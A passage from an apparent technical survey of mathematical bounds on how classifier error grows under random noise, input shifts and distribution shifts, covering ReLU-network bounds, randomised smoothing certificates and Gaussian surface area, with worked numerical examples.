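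The evidence on curvature is weaker. Fawzi and colleagues couldn't estimate κ for a whole network, so they drew two-dimensional slices of three classifiers' boundaries near randomly chosen inputs. The slices look almost straight except where three regions meet. For one classifier, the curvature of the slices would satisfy the condition down to about k = d/1000. They acknowledge that this curvature is not the theorem's κ, which is determined by the worst point on the entire boundary.

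In *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues (2024) directly counted how often random noise changed the label given by a network that classifies pictures as cats or aeroplanes. Of 2,000 random perturbations of one aeroplane picture, with a maximum pixel change of 0.3, four caused a mistake (0.2%). For one cat picture and a maximum change of 1.6, 83 of 2,000 did (4.15%). Two pictures are too few to estimate the error rate on a test set, but even strong random noise rarely moved these two across the decision boundary.

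### Deep ReLU networks without a curvature condition

Many modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. A ball on the sharp side of a crease can't touch the crease, so κ is infinite and the curvature theorem doesn't apply as stated. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) uses the flat pieces instead.

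Her networks are fully connected, with any number of ReLU layers and a single output unit that chooses between two labels. The weights may be trained or random. The perturbation has a fixed length r and a uniformly random direction. She starts with a single linear unit and an input at distance a from its boundary. A perturbation changes the label only if it moves the input into the part of the sphere of radius r that lies beyond the boundary. This cap covers at most a fraction exp(−a²d/(2r²)) of the sphere, where d is the input dimension. If r is less than a, the cap is empty and the label can't change.

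For the deep network, she divides the input space into cells. Within one cell, every ReLU is either on throughout or off throughout, so the network is linear there and returns one label. Each cell is convex and has at most N flat faces, where N is the total number of units. The whole network may have exponentially many cells, but a perturbation that starts in one of them only needs to avoid its own N faces. Adding up the probabilities of crossing each face gives

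P(the label changes) ≤ N · exp(−a²d/(2r²)),

where a is now the distance from the input to the nearest face of any cell. The arrangement of the units in layers doesn't matter, only their number.

For d = 784, a = 1 and a network with 1,000 hidden units and one output unit, the exponent at r = 5 is −15.7 and the bound is 0.016%. The bound rises to 34% at r = 7 and passes 100% just above r = 7.5. In general, it is vacuous once r exceeds a√(d/(2 ln N)). This limit falls slowly as the network grows because it depends on N only through the logarithm, and for a million units it is still 5.3. Kůrková emphasises that the bound improves with dimension at a fixed length r. For Gaussian noise, however, r is near σ√d and the bound becomes N · exp(−a²/(2σ²)), which does not depend on d.

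The bound's weak point is a, which Kůrková measures as the distance to the nearest face of a cell. At most faces, a hidden unit switches on or off but the label doesn't change, so the nearest face can be much closer than the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and 1,000 hidden units have faces spread evenly over distances from 0 to 10. The nearest face is then at about 0.01, and the bound is vacuous for any r above 0.075, although no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the label. Adding units can therefore loosen the bound much more through its effect on a than through its effect on N.

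Kůrková excludes inputs very close to a face. She puts the width of the excluded zone on the order of 1/d, but her formula gives r√(2 ln N/d), which shrinks only as 1/√d. She also states that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, so it does not cover any of the four networks that Fawzi and colleagues measured.

### From single inputs to an error curve

Each of these results concerns one input, but together they limit the flip rate, and the error can't rise by more than that. If noise of scale σ changes the label of input i with probability at most hᵢ, then

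corrupted error ≤ clean error + average of the hᵢ.

Distance to the boundary gives an additive bound on the corrupted error, namely the clean error plus the average probability that corruption flips a prediction. Suppose the boundaries are flat, half the inputs are at distance 1 and half at distance 2, and the clean error is 5%. At σ = 0.5 the average flip probability is about 1.1%, so the corrupted error is at most about 6.1%.

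The inputs near the boundary contribute almost all of that average, and the mean distance reveals little about how many there are. One remedy is to limit the area of the boundary, which in turn limits how many inputs can be close to it; another is to infer distances from a measured error rate. von Berg and colleagues instead assume that the data satisfy an isoperimetric condition. It requires that any function of the input with Lipschitz constant L stay close to its average, with the probability of a deviation of t or more at most

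2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

The constant c reflects how widely the data are spread. Gaussian data satisfy the condition, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere.

An input's distance to the boundary is such a function, with L = 1, since moving the input by one unit changes the distance by at most one. Under the condition, most inputs therefore lie close to the average distance, which von Berg and colleagues call the class stability, S. They show that the share of inputs closer to the boundary than S/2 is at most exp(−dS²/(8c)), which is 2% for c = 1, d = 784 and S = 0.2.

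### How many parameters a large average distance needs

Whether a classifier can have a large S while also fitting its training data depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Let n be the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. The main result of von Berg and colleagues is that, with high probability over the training sample, any classifier whose training error is at least ε below the lowest true error available in its class has

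S < max{ (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · ln(6K/ε)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. When d is large and p is at least n, the first term dominates. For S to stay at a fixed size as n and d grow, p has to grow in proportion to n·d.

A classifier with a large S behaves like a smooth function of the input, and under the isoperimetric condition smooth functions are nearly constant over the data. One such function, chosen in advance, matches the noise in n labels with probability roughly exp(−ndS²/c), up to constants in the exponent. The class must therefore contain about exp(ndS²/c) functions to have a good chance that at least one fits. The logarithm of this number corresponds to p, so p is of order ndS²/c.

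The result assumes that the inputs come from a bounded, connected region and satisfy the isoperimetric condition. The class of classifiers must be finite, as it is when a computer stores each parameter with limited precision, and its logarithmic size p must be at least n. Each classifier's region for the positive label must include its boundary, and the sample must be large enough for the given ε. Finally, even the best classifier in the class must have a true error of at least ε, because the labels contain noise or the class doesn't contain the true rule. The argument needs this last assumption because, without noise to fit, a small training error need not reduce robustness.

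A second version covers infinite classes built from Lipschitz scores. It replaces S with the average of |g|/L, the radius that the Lipschitz argument guarantees, and gives the same order n·d up to a logarithmic factor. Having too few parameters therefore limits both the average Lipschitz guarantee and the average distance.

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 features, so n·d is 47 million. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 features, it is 154 million. Because K is unknown, these figures are orders of growth, not thresholds. The relevant dimension may also be smaller than the number of features. If MNIST images vary in only 20 independent ways, the requirement drops to 1.2 million.

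A small S matters less for random noise than for worst-case perturbations. With p close to n, the limit on S is of order √(c/d). If the boundary is flat enough for the factor √d to apply, random noise would have to reach a length of order √c before it mattered. For data with a typical length of 1, c is about 1, so the noise would be about as long as the input. Small models that fit noisy labels may therefore still degrade gracefully under Gaussian noise, although the result rules out worst-case stability for them.

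Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All reached at least 99% training accuracy, apart from one narrow network that they excluded. To estimate each input's distance, they attacked it with increasingly large perturbations until the label changed, which overestimates the distance whenever the attack misses a smaller perturbation that would change the label. S rose with width and then levelled off. The widest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, a quarter of n·d, so S began to level off before the networks reached the nominally required size. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the stability of the best classifier available to them, although test accuracy was only about 50%. On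 artificial Gaussian data with a large spread, and hence a large c, S eventually fell as the networks grew wider.

Having enough parameters is necessary in this theory, but von Berg and colleagues leave open whether it is sufficient. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that it is. It proves that, for clustered data, some two-layer ReLU networks have both a small test error and a distance to the boundary of order √d, the best possible order in that setting. However, when there are many clusters and training reaches a low enough loss, gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to a network that also classifies new data well but has a distance of smaller order.

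## Bounds that multiply the error rate

The distance to the boundary is hard to compute, but anyone with a labelled test set can measure the error rate under noise by adding noise to the inputs and counting the mistakes. Another family of bounds uses this error rate to bound the error under a different noise distribution. These bounds treat the classifier as a black box. The set of inputs it misclassifies stays the same, and changing the noise only changes how much probability falls on each part of that set. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the idea in a general form, using the probability of an outcome under one noise distribution to bound its probability under any other.

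### From heavier noise to lighter noise

Write e(σ) for the error under Gaussian noise of scale σ. At that scale, a noise vector of length ℓ has a density proportional to σ^(−d) · exp(−ℓ²/(2σ²)). For two scales σ₁ < σ₂, the density of the lighter noise divided by that of the heavier noise is

(σ₂/σ₁)^d · exp(−(ℓ²/2)(1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²)).

The exponential never exceeds 1, so the lighter noise has at most (σ₂/σ₁)^d times the density of the heavier noise at every point. Adding up over the error set gives

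e(σ₁) ≤ (σ₂/σ₁)^d · e(σ₂).

If σ₂ is 10% larger than σ₁, the factor is 1.1 at d = 1, about 17 at d = 30 and about 10³² at d = 784. With 30 features, if the error is 1% under the heavier noise, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 17% under the lighter noise. With 784 features, the bound is vacuous unless the error under the heavier noise is below 10⁻³², which is too small for any test to establish.

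The factor is this large because the density ratio peaks at length zero, where high-dimensional noise almost never falls. At the typical length of the lighter noise, the ratio is 1.3 for d = 30 and about 800 for d = 784. In the exact worst case, the error set is a ball centred on the input. If the ball gives a 1% error at σ₂, it gives 4.3% at σ₁ for d = 30, well below the bound of 17%. For d = 784 it gives 92%, because the ball's radius falls between the typical lengths of the two noises. When d is large, a low error at one noise level therefore guarantees very little about the error under slightly lighter noise.

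### From lighter noise to heavier noise

Graceful degradation concerns the opposite direction, where the noise gets stronger, and there no fixed factor exists. Noise that is uniform in a ball shows why. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes within distance r₁ of an input and always makes one beyond it. Its error is zero for noise in a ball of radius r₁. For a larger radius r₂, the error is the share of the larger ball's volume that lies outside the smaller one:

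1 − (r₁/r₂)^d.

With r₂ 10% larger than r₁, this is 9% at d = 1, 94% at d = 30 and almost 100% at d = 784. No finite multiple of zero can bound any of these values. Gaussian noise has a milder form of the same asymmetry. The ratio of the heavier noise's density to the lighter noise's grows without limit as ℓ increases, so a small enough error in a distant region can grow by any factor.

A bound still exists, because the regions where the ratio is enormous are also rare under the heavier noise. It limits the slope of the error curve. Let S be the squared length of the noise divided by σ². S is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. Increasing σ changes the logarithm of the density at a rate of (S − d)/σ: long noise vectors become more likely and short ones less likely. The slope of the error curve is therefore 1/σ times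 the covariance between S and a variable that equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. That variable has variance e(1 − e). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|de/dσ| ≤ √(2d · e(1 − e)) / σ.

The bound also holds for the average error over many inputs, because √(e(1 − e)) is concave in e, so its average is at most its value at the average e.

To get from a slope to a finite change in noise, divide both sides by 2√(e(1 − e)). The left side is then the slope of arcsin√e, and integrating from σ₁ to σ₂ gives

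arcsin√e(σ₂) ≤ arcsin√e(σ₁) + √(d/2) · ln(σ₂/σ₁).

The bound is vacuous once the right side reaches π/2, because it then allows an error of 100%. For d = 30, an initial error of 3% and 10% more noise, the right side is 0.174 + 0.369 = 0.543, so the error is at most sin²(0.543), about 27%. For d = 784 and the same increase in noise, the second term alone is 1.89, so the bound is vacuous. With an initial error of 3%, the bound becomes vacuous after 7.3% more noise at d = 784 and after 3.6% more at d = 3072. The useful range shrinks roughly as 1/√d, much more slowly than the power of d in the density ratio would suggest.

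### The steepest error curve

For a given error, the covariance with the squared length is largest when the error set consists of the longest noise vectors, those that end outside a sphere of radius ρ centred on the input. The error is then the probability that the noise is longer than ρ. Noise lengths concentrate near σ√d, so the error is close to zero while σ√d is clearly below ρ and close to 100% once it is clearly above. At d = 784 and an error of 50%, raising σ by 1% adds about 16 percentage points to the error, and the slope bound gives a maximum of 20.

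The same error set is also the worst for a finite increase in noise. The table shows how far 10% more noise can raise an error of 3%:

| d | Linear classifier | Error set outside a sphere | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 15% | 27% |
| 784 | 4.4% | 97% | vacuous |

At d = 784, a sharper proof would hardly help. Any bound that uses only the dimension and the initial error must allow an error rate of 97%, because the sphere reaches that rate. To rule out such a curve, a bound must also use some information about the error set's shape, such as the flatness assumed in the bounds based on distance to the boundary.

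Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, wanted to add light noise to inputs near the boundary and heavier noise to inputs far from it. They asked what the label probabilities at one input guarantee about its neighbours. If an input and its neighbour receive noise of different scales, the worst-case error set is a ball or the outside of a ball, as above, but its centre lies on the line through both inputs. The set's probabilities are calculated from a non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes squared distances from a point other than the centre of the noise.

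Suppose that a classifier assigns the same label to one input 99.9% of the time under noise of scale σ₀, and that a neighbouring input receives lighter noise of scale σ₁. Súkeník and colleagues show that the guarantee fails, even for a neighbour at distance zero, if σ₁/σ₀ is below 0.908 for MNIST, 0.953 for CIFAR-10 or 0.994 for ImageNet images with 196,608 features. The noise can therefore be reduced by at most 9.2%, 4.7% and 0.6% respectively. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, as in the slope bound, because the number of features d grows about 4-fold from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and 64-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

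None of these bounds applies when σ₁ is zero, because σ₂/σ₁ would be infinite. They apply if the supposedly clean inputs already contain Gaussian noise of scale σ₀, for example from a camera sensor. The variances of independent noise add, so extra noise of scale σ raises the total scale to √(σ₀² + σ²), and extra noise of scale 0.46σ₀ raises it by 10%. The clean error in the multiplicative definition is then the error at σ₀.

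### Noise around a shifted input

Now let σ stay the same while the input moves by a vector δ of length r, as when a sensor acquires a constant offset on top of its usual noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a sharp bound for this case. In terms of the error, if the classifier errs with probability μ under noise around the original input, then its error under noise around the shifted input is at most

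Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error of 3% can grow to at most 8.4% for r = σ/2, 18.9% for r = σ and 54.7% for r = 2σ.

The proof uses the likelihood-ratio test from statistics. A tester sees one noisy input and has to decide whether the noise was centred on x or on x + δ. The tester may wrongly report a shift with probability at most μ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test most likely to detect a real shift reports one wherever the density around x + δ, divided by the density around x, exceeds some threshold. Another possible test reports a shift whenever the input falls in the error set. The error set has probability μ before the shift, so this test meets the limit on false reports, and the error set's probability after the shift cannot exceed the best test's probability of detecting the shift.

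For two Gaussians with the same σ, the density ratio at a point z is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The best region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. If μ is below 50%, this boundary lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original input, and the shift brings the input r closer. This gives the formula, which is exact for a linear classifier when the shift points straight at its boundary.

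The dimension d does not appear because a shift changes the noise distribution along only one direction. A change in σ alters all d noise components, and their effects on the length of the noise vector add up. Cohen and colleagues also cite a later result that connects the bound to the Lipschitz argument by showing that, for any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the noisy error is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. Adding noise therefore limits the slope even for a large network, where such a limit is otherwise missing or hard to compute.

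The bound also holds for the error averaged over inputs if each input moves by at most r, again by concavity. If half the inputs have a noisy error of 1% and half have 5%, a shift of length σ raises these to at most 9.2% and 26%, which average 17.6%. Applying the formula directly to the average of 3% gives 18.9%, which is slightly looser but requires measuring only the average error.

When inputs shift by different amounts, the error can be larger than the average shift suggests. Suppose every input has a noisy error of 3% and the average shift is σ/2. If all inputs shift equally, the error is at most 8.4%. An attacker who leaves three quarters of the inputs unchanged and shifts the rest by 2σ can raise the error to 15.9% with the same average shift.

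The bound depends on the dimension d again when the limit applies to each feature separately. Changing all d features by ε moves the input a distance of ε√d, so the bound becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε√d/σ). With μ = 3%, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 4.8% at d = 30, 22% at d = 784 and 63% at d = 3072.

### Randomised smoothing

The shift bound supplies the certificate for randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input. With two labels, the vote stays correct as long as the noisy error is below 50%. If the noisy error at an input is 3%, the shift bound guarantees this for every shift shorter than 1.88σ. With more labels, let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The certified radius is then

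R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and certified a sample of 500 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated:

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
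| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

A larger σ allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97. In the first row, a network that can cope with this random noise has a guarantee against worst-case perturbations only up to length 0.5, about 200 times shorter.

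No larger radius can be guaranteed from the label probabilities alone, since a linear classifier with the same probabilities would fail just beyond R. But a particular classifier may be robust well beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give a one-feature example in which the base classifier errs only in an interval around zero. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, the noisy error at zero is 46%, so the certified radius is 0.1. Moving the input in either direction only lowers the error, so the majority vote is correct everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

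Sampling also limits the certified radius. Nobody can compute the label probabilities of a neural network exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p_A. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero near that radius, whatever the shape of the true error curve. With 100,000 copies, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

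### Limits on each feature

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that dividing a certified Euclidean radius by √d gives a certified limit on the change in each feature. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3072 and p_A = 99%, smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies changes of up to 0.042σ per feature. In 2020 several groups asked whether a different noise distribution could avoid the factor √d.

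Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that it cannot if the noise is independent, symmetric, continuous and identically distributed across features. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all the features and compares the total with a threshold. A change of ε in every feature moves the total by εd. The noise in the total has standard deviation σ√d, whatever distribution the individual values follow. The change therefore overwhelms the noise once ε√d/σ is large. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any variable strays far from its mean, turns this into a cap on the certified change per feature:

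ε ≤ (σ / (2√(2d))) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With two labels and p_A = 99%, the cap on the certified radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.128σ, about three times the radius certified with Gaussian noise. Other noise distributions might increase the radius by a constant factor, but they cannot change how it depends on d.

Uniform noise does worse than Gaussian noise. If each feature receives noise between −b and b, the possible noisy inputs form a cube. Moving every feature by ε leaves an overlap of (1 − ε/(2b))^d between the old cube and the new one, and the cap becomes 2b/d. At d = 3072 that is 0.0011σ, less than a thirtieth of what Gaussian noise certifies at p_A = 99%. Kumar and colleagues found in tests on CIFAR-10 that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the noise distribution made almost no difference to how often the base classifier was right, so a new shape would not help by raising the label probabilities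 either. They mention concurrent work by Blum and colleagues that shows the same difficulty for per-feature limits.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the negative result to any smoothing method that uses only the probability of correct classification under noise. As the input dimension d grows, no such method can certify non-trivial accuracy against per-feature changes of order 1/√d or against Euclidean perturbations of a fixed length. Gaussian noise is optimal in its dependence on d, up to constants. One way to avoid this limit is to collect more information about the base classifier. The paper cites an algorithm that does so by computing many moments, but it is 100 times slower.

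A factor of 1/√d in such results may reflect only how the noise is measured. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a theorem by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. The theorem caps the certified Euclidean radius at 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains about a fraction p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d, so the cap barely changes with dimension. At p_A = 99%, it is 5.3σ for d = 784 and 5.1σ for d = 3072. The cap shrinks as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise is fixed.

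The effect of additional features also depends on whether they carry new information. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and divides the noise scale by 4, so the larger image can tolerate about four times the σ. Its √d is also four times as large, so the two effects cancel in the per-feature limit. The columns of a medical table with 30 different measurements can't be averaged this way, so the factor √d remains.

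### When the whole data distribution shifts

Outside the laboratory, inputs rarely all move by the same amount. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, limit only the average distance, known as the Wasserstein distance, between the original inputs and their shifted versions. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and returns the resulting label without a vote. If ε is the average distance, Gaussian noise of scale σ ensures that its accuracy changes by at most

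erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

For a single input, this is the largest rise in error that the shift bound allows from any initial error. Because it is a concave function of the distance, its value at the average shift also limits the average rise in error, even when an attacker concentrates the shifts on a few vulnerable inputs. In the earlier example, with a noisy error of 3% and an average shift of σ/2, it limits the error to 22.7%, above the 15.9% that the attacker reached. It is looser when all shifts are equal, where the shift bound gives 8.4%.

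Kumar and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network under changes in colour. They describe a colour shift by three numbers, for red, green and blue, and add the noise to these instead of to the 3,072 pixel values. A shift can therefore be visually obvious and very long in pixel space but still small compared with the noise. At σ = 10, one of their settings, doubling the red intensity of every image before rescaling (a shift of length 1) lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

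The certified accuracy is 87.9% for hue shifts of any size, because hue is an angle, and after a uniformly random rotation it has the same distribution whether or not it was shifted beforehand. A similar method for colour, which keeps one randomly chosen channel and discards the other two, gives 87.1%. Certification took about 25 seconds for the whole distribution. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each image, although their certificates cover individual predictions, while the certificates here cover only overall accuracy.

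Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do not add noise to the inputs. They measure the change between an original distribution P and a new one Q by the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Its square is 1 minus the integral of √(pq), where p and q are the two densities. Their bound uses the mean and variance of the classifier's loss on P. When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the variance is e(1 − e), and their formula simplifies to

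arcsin√e(Q) ≤ arcsin√e(P) + arccos(1 − H²).

This bound has the same form as the integrated slope bound. With an initial error of 3%, the error on Q is at most 9.6% for H = 0.1 and about 26% for H = 0.25. For Gaussian noise that becomes 10% stronger, the bound is 26% at d = 30, close to the slope bound's 27%, and both bounds are vacuous at d = 784.

The method does not require access to the network's weights. A version for finite samples corrects for error in estimating the mean and variance. Weber and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet, and to the language model BERT. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of its kind at that scale.

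The bound's usefulness depends on the kind of shift. Kumar and colleagues object that measures of this type reach their maximum as soon as two distributions stop overlapping. If someone brightens every photograph imperceptibly, the new photographs may have no exact counterpart among the old ones, so H can be 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. The Hellinger distance H is better suited to changes in how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose two equally common classes change to a ratio of 80 to 20, while the images within each class stay the same. Then H is 0.23, and the general formula allows an error rate of 3% to rise to at most 23%. The true maximum is 4.8%, which occurs when all the mistakes are in the class that became more common. The general bound is looser because it also allows the images within each class to change.

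### Recent certificates

The certificates of Cohen and colleagues apply to individual inputs, and certified accuracy on a test set does not by itself bound the error on the whole population. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the population error within a certified radius for ReLU networks with two labels. The classifier takes a majority vote over predictions made with noise in both the inputs and the weights. With high probability over the training sample, its error on new data under any perturbation within that radius is at most a strict form of the training error plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

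Unlike the black-box bounds, this one depends on the network's weights. Both the radius and the additional term involve the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product of these norms is the loose Lipschitz estimate discussed earlier. Jin and colleagues use the result to justify a training penalty that keeps the norms small, and report that the penalty improves certified robustness on a range of datasets with little overhead.

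Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed for certification by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, guarantees only that, on average, at most a share α of future inputs will be approved even though a perturbation has changed the label. They run the compute-intensive certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration inputs, then choose a threshold for the network's top score on a single noisy copy of each input, so that inputs without a certificate rarely pass. At test time, ProxC approves an input if its top score on one noisy copy passes the threshold.

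The shift bound limits how often such inputs may pass during calibration. To keep the rate at α after a perturbation of length r, the rate on unperturbed inputs must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). For α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calibration rule counts at least one failure among n + 1 inputs, so with 500 inputs the rate cannot be set below 0.2%. That would explain why Zargarbashi and colleagues give no result for the basic method at r = 0.75.

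On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network and σ = 0.5, the loss of coverage grows quickly with r:

| Radius | Images certified by smoothing | Images approved by ProxC | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

Certification takes one pass through the network instead of 1,950. Including the 50 passes used to choose the label, the total falls from 2,000 to 51. If the system runs the full certificate whenever the one-pass test rejects an image, it accepts 72.4% of images at r = 0.14 with an average of 829 passes. The method also works for text. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, the full certificate covers 89.3% of articles against the insertion of one token (a word or part of a word), and ProxC accepts 70.7%.

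Part of the lost coverage comes from the concavity step. The basic method applies the shift bound once, to the average over calibration inputs, which gives a looser result than applying it to each input and then averaging. A second version applies the bound to each input first, which requires up to 20,000 noisy copies per calibration input. With a vision transformer that first removes noise from the image, the second version approves 49.8% of ImageNet images at r = 0.5, compared with 37.5% for the basic method and 68.4% for full smoothing. At r = 0.75, where the basic method has no result, the second version approves 38.9%.

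## Bounds from the area of the decision boundary

In high dimension, an input's error rate can jump from 3% to 97% when the noise grows by 10% if the error set surrounds the input like a shell. A boundary must be very large to surround each input this way. Limiting the boundary's area therefore limits how many inputs can be close to it, which limits the average flip rate. The theory is simplest when the inputs and the noise are Gaussian.

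### Noise sensitivity

Let x be a Gaussian input whose d features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Replace it by

y = √(1 − t²) · x + t · z,

where z is fresh noise with the same distribution as x. The variances add up to 1, so y also has this distribution. At t = 0 the input is unchanged, and at t = 1 it is entirely new. The noise sensitivity at t is the probability that the classifier gives x and y different labels.

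For a linear boundary through the origin, only the components of x and z perpendicular to the boundary matter. Call them u and v. They are independent standard normals, so the point (u, v) lies in a uniformly random direction from the origin of a plane. The label of x depends on the sign of u, and the label of y on the sign of √(1 − t²)·u + t·v. These signs change across two lines that meet at an angle of arcsin(t). The labels differ when (u, v) falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which has probability

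arcsin(t)/π.

This is 3.2% at t = 0.1, 10% at t = 0.31 and 50% at t = 1, in any dimension. For small t it is nearly proportional to t. The error curve for inputs at a fixed distance from the boundary is flat at first, but Gaussian inputs lie at all distances, so even faint noise moves a few of them across the boundary.

Kane (2009), in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials*, extends the calculation to curved boundaries. As φ goes from 0 to 2π, the point cos(φ)·x + sin(φ)·z traces a closed loop. Any two points on the loop separated by an angle θ = arcsin(t) have the same joint distribution as x and y. The loop crosses a linear boundary through the origin twice, and a boundary defined by a polynomial of degree D at most 2D times. The flip rate is therefore at most D·arcsin(t)/π. For a sphere or any other quadratic boundary, this bound is 6.4% at t = 0.1.

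The loop also limits how fast the flip rate can grow for any classifier. A move of 3θ consists of three steps of θ, each with the same flip probability, and the labels at the two ends can differ only if at least one step flips the label. The flip rate at 3θ is therefore at most three times the rate at θ. For example, a flip rate of 1% at t = 0.1 implies at most 3% at t = 0.296. At d = 784, the corresponding bound for a single input became vacuous after 7.3% more noise. The bound here has no dimension factor because it averages over Gaussian inputs.

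### Gaussian surface area

Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008), in *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area*, use the size of a region's boundary to measure how hard the region is to learn. They define this size as the Gaussian surface area, Γ, which is the probability that a Gaussian input falls in the layer of thickness δ just outside the region, divided by δ, in the limit as δ shrinks to zero. For a smooth boundary, Γ equals the ordinary surface area with each piece weighted by the Gaussian density there.

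Distant parts of the boundary count for little, so an infinite flat boundary has a finite area. At distance a from the origin, the area is exp(−a²/2)/√(2π), which is at most 0.40. (The introduction of the paper prints this maximum as √(2/π), or 0.80, but the calculation later in the paper gives the correct value.)

The general bound is

flip rate ≤ √(2/π) · arcsin(t) · Γ.

The bound follows from a theorem by Ledoux, which Klivans and colleagues quote. The theorem limits the probability that x is inside the region and y outside to arcsin(t)·Γ/√(2π). The opposite crossing is equally likely, so the bound on the probability of a crossing in either direction is twice that. For a linear boundary through the origin, Γ = 1/√(2π) and the bound equals the exact value, arcsin(t)/π, which confirms the constants. Klivans and colleagues simplify the bound, and their version gives 5.0% instead of 3.2% for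 this boundary at t = 0.1.

Kane's loop helps explain the factor √(2/π). As φ increases, the point moves with a velocity that is a standard Gaussian vector, independent of its position. Its speed perpendicular to any piece of the boundary averages √(2/π), so the expected number of crossings per unit of angle is √(2/π)·Γ. A flip requires at least one crossing. Neeman (2013), in *Testing surface area with arbitrary accuracy*, traces this kind of argument to Buffon's needle problem, in which a needle's length can be estimated from how often it crosses the lines on a floor when dropped.

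The bound is loose when the path crosses the boundary more than once, since a second crossing can restore the original label. Neeman points out that tiny wiggles in the boundary can increase its area without limit while hardly changing the flip rate. The area therefore gives an upper bound on the flip rate but no lower bound.

### Where the dimension enters

Consider a region defined by k linear conditions that must all hold. Klivans and colleagues publish a bound by Nazarov on its area:

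Γ ≤ √(2 ln k) + 2.

The proof separates the faces of the region by their distance from the origin. Each face farther away than √(2 ln k) has an area below 1/k, so these faces have a total area of less than 1. For the nearer faces, Nazarov proves that dividing each face's area by 1 plus its distance gives values that sum to at most 1. Since these distances are at most √(2 ln k), the nearer faces have a total area of at most √(2 ln k) + 1.

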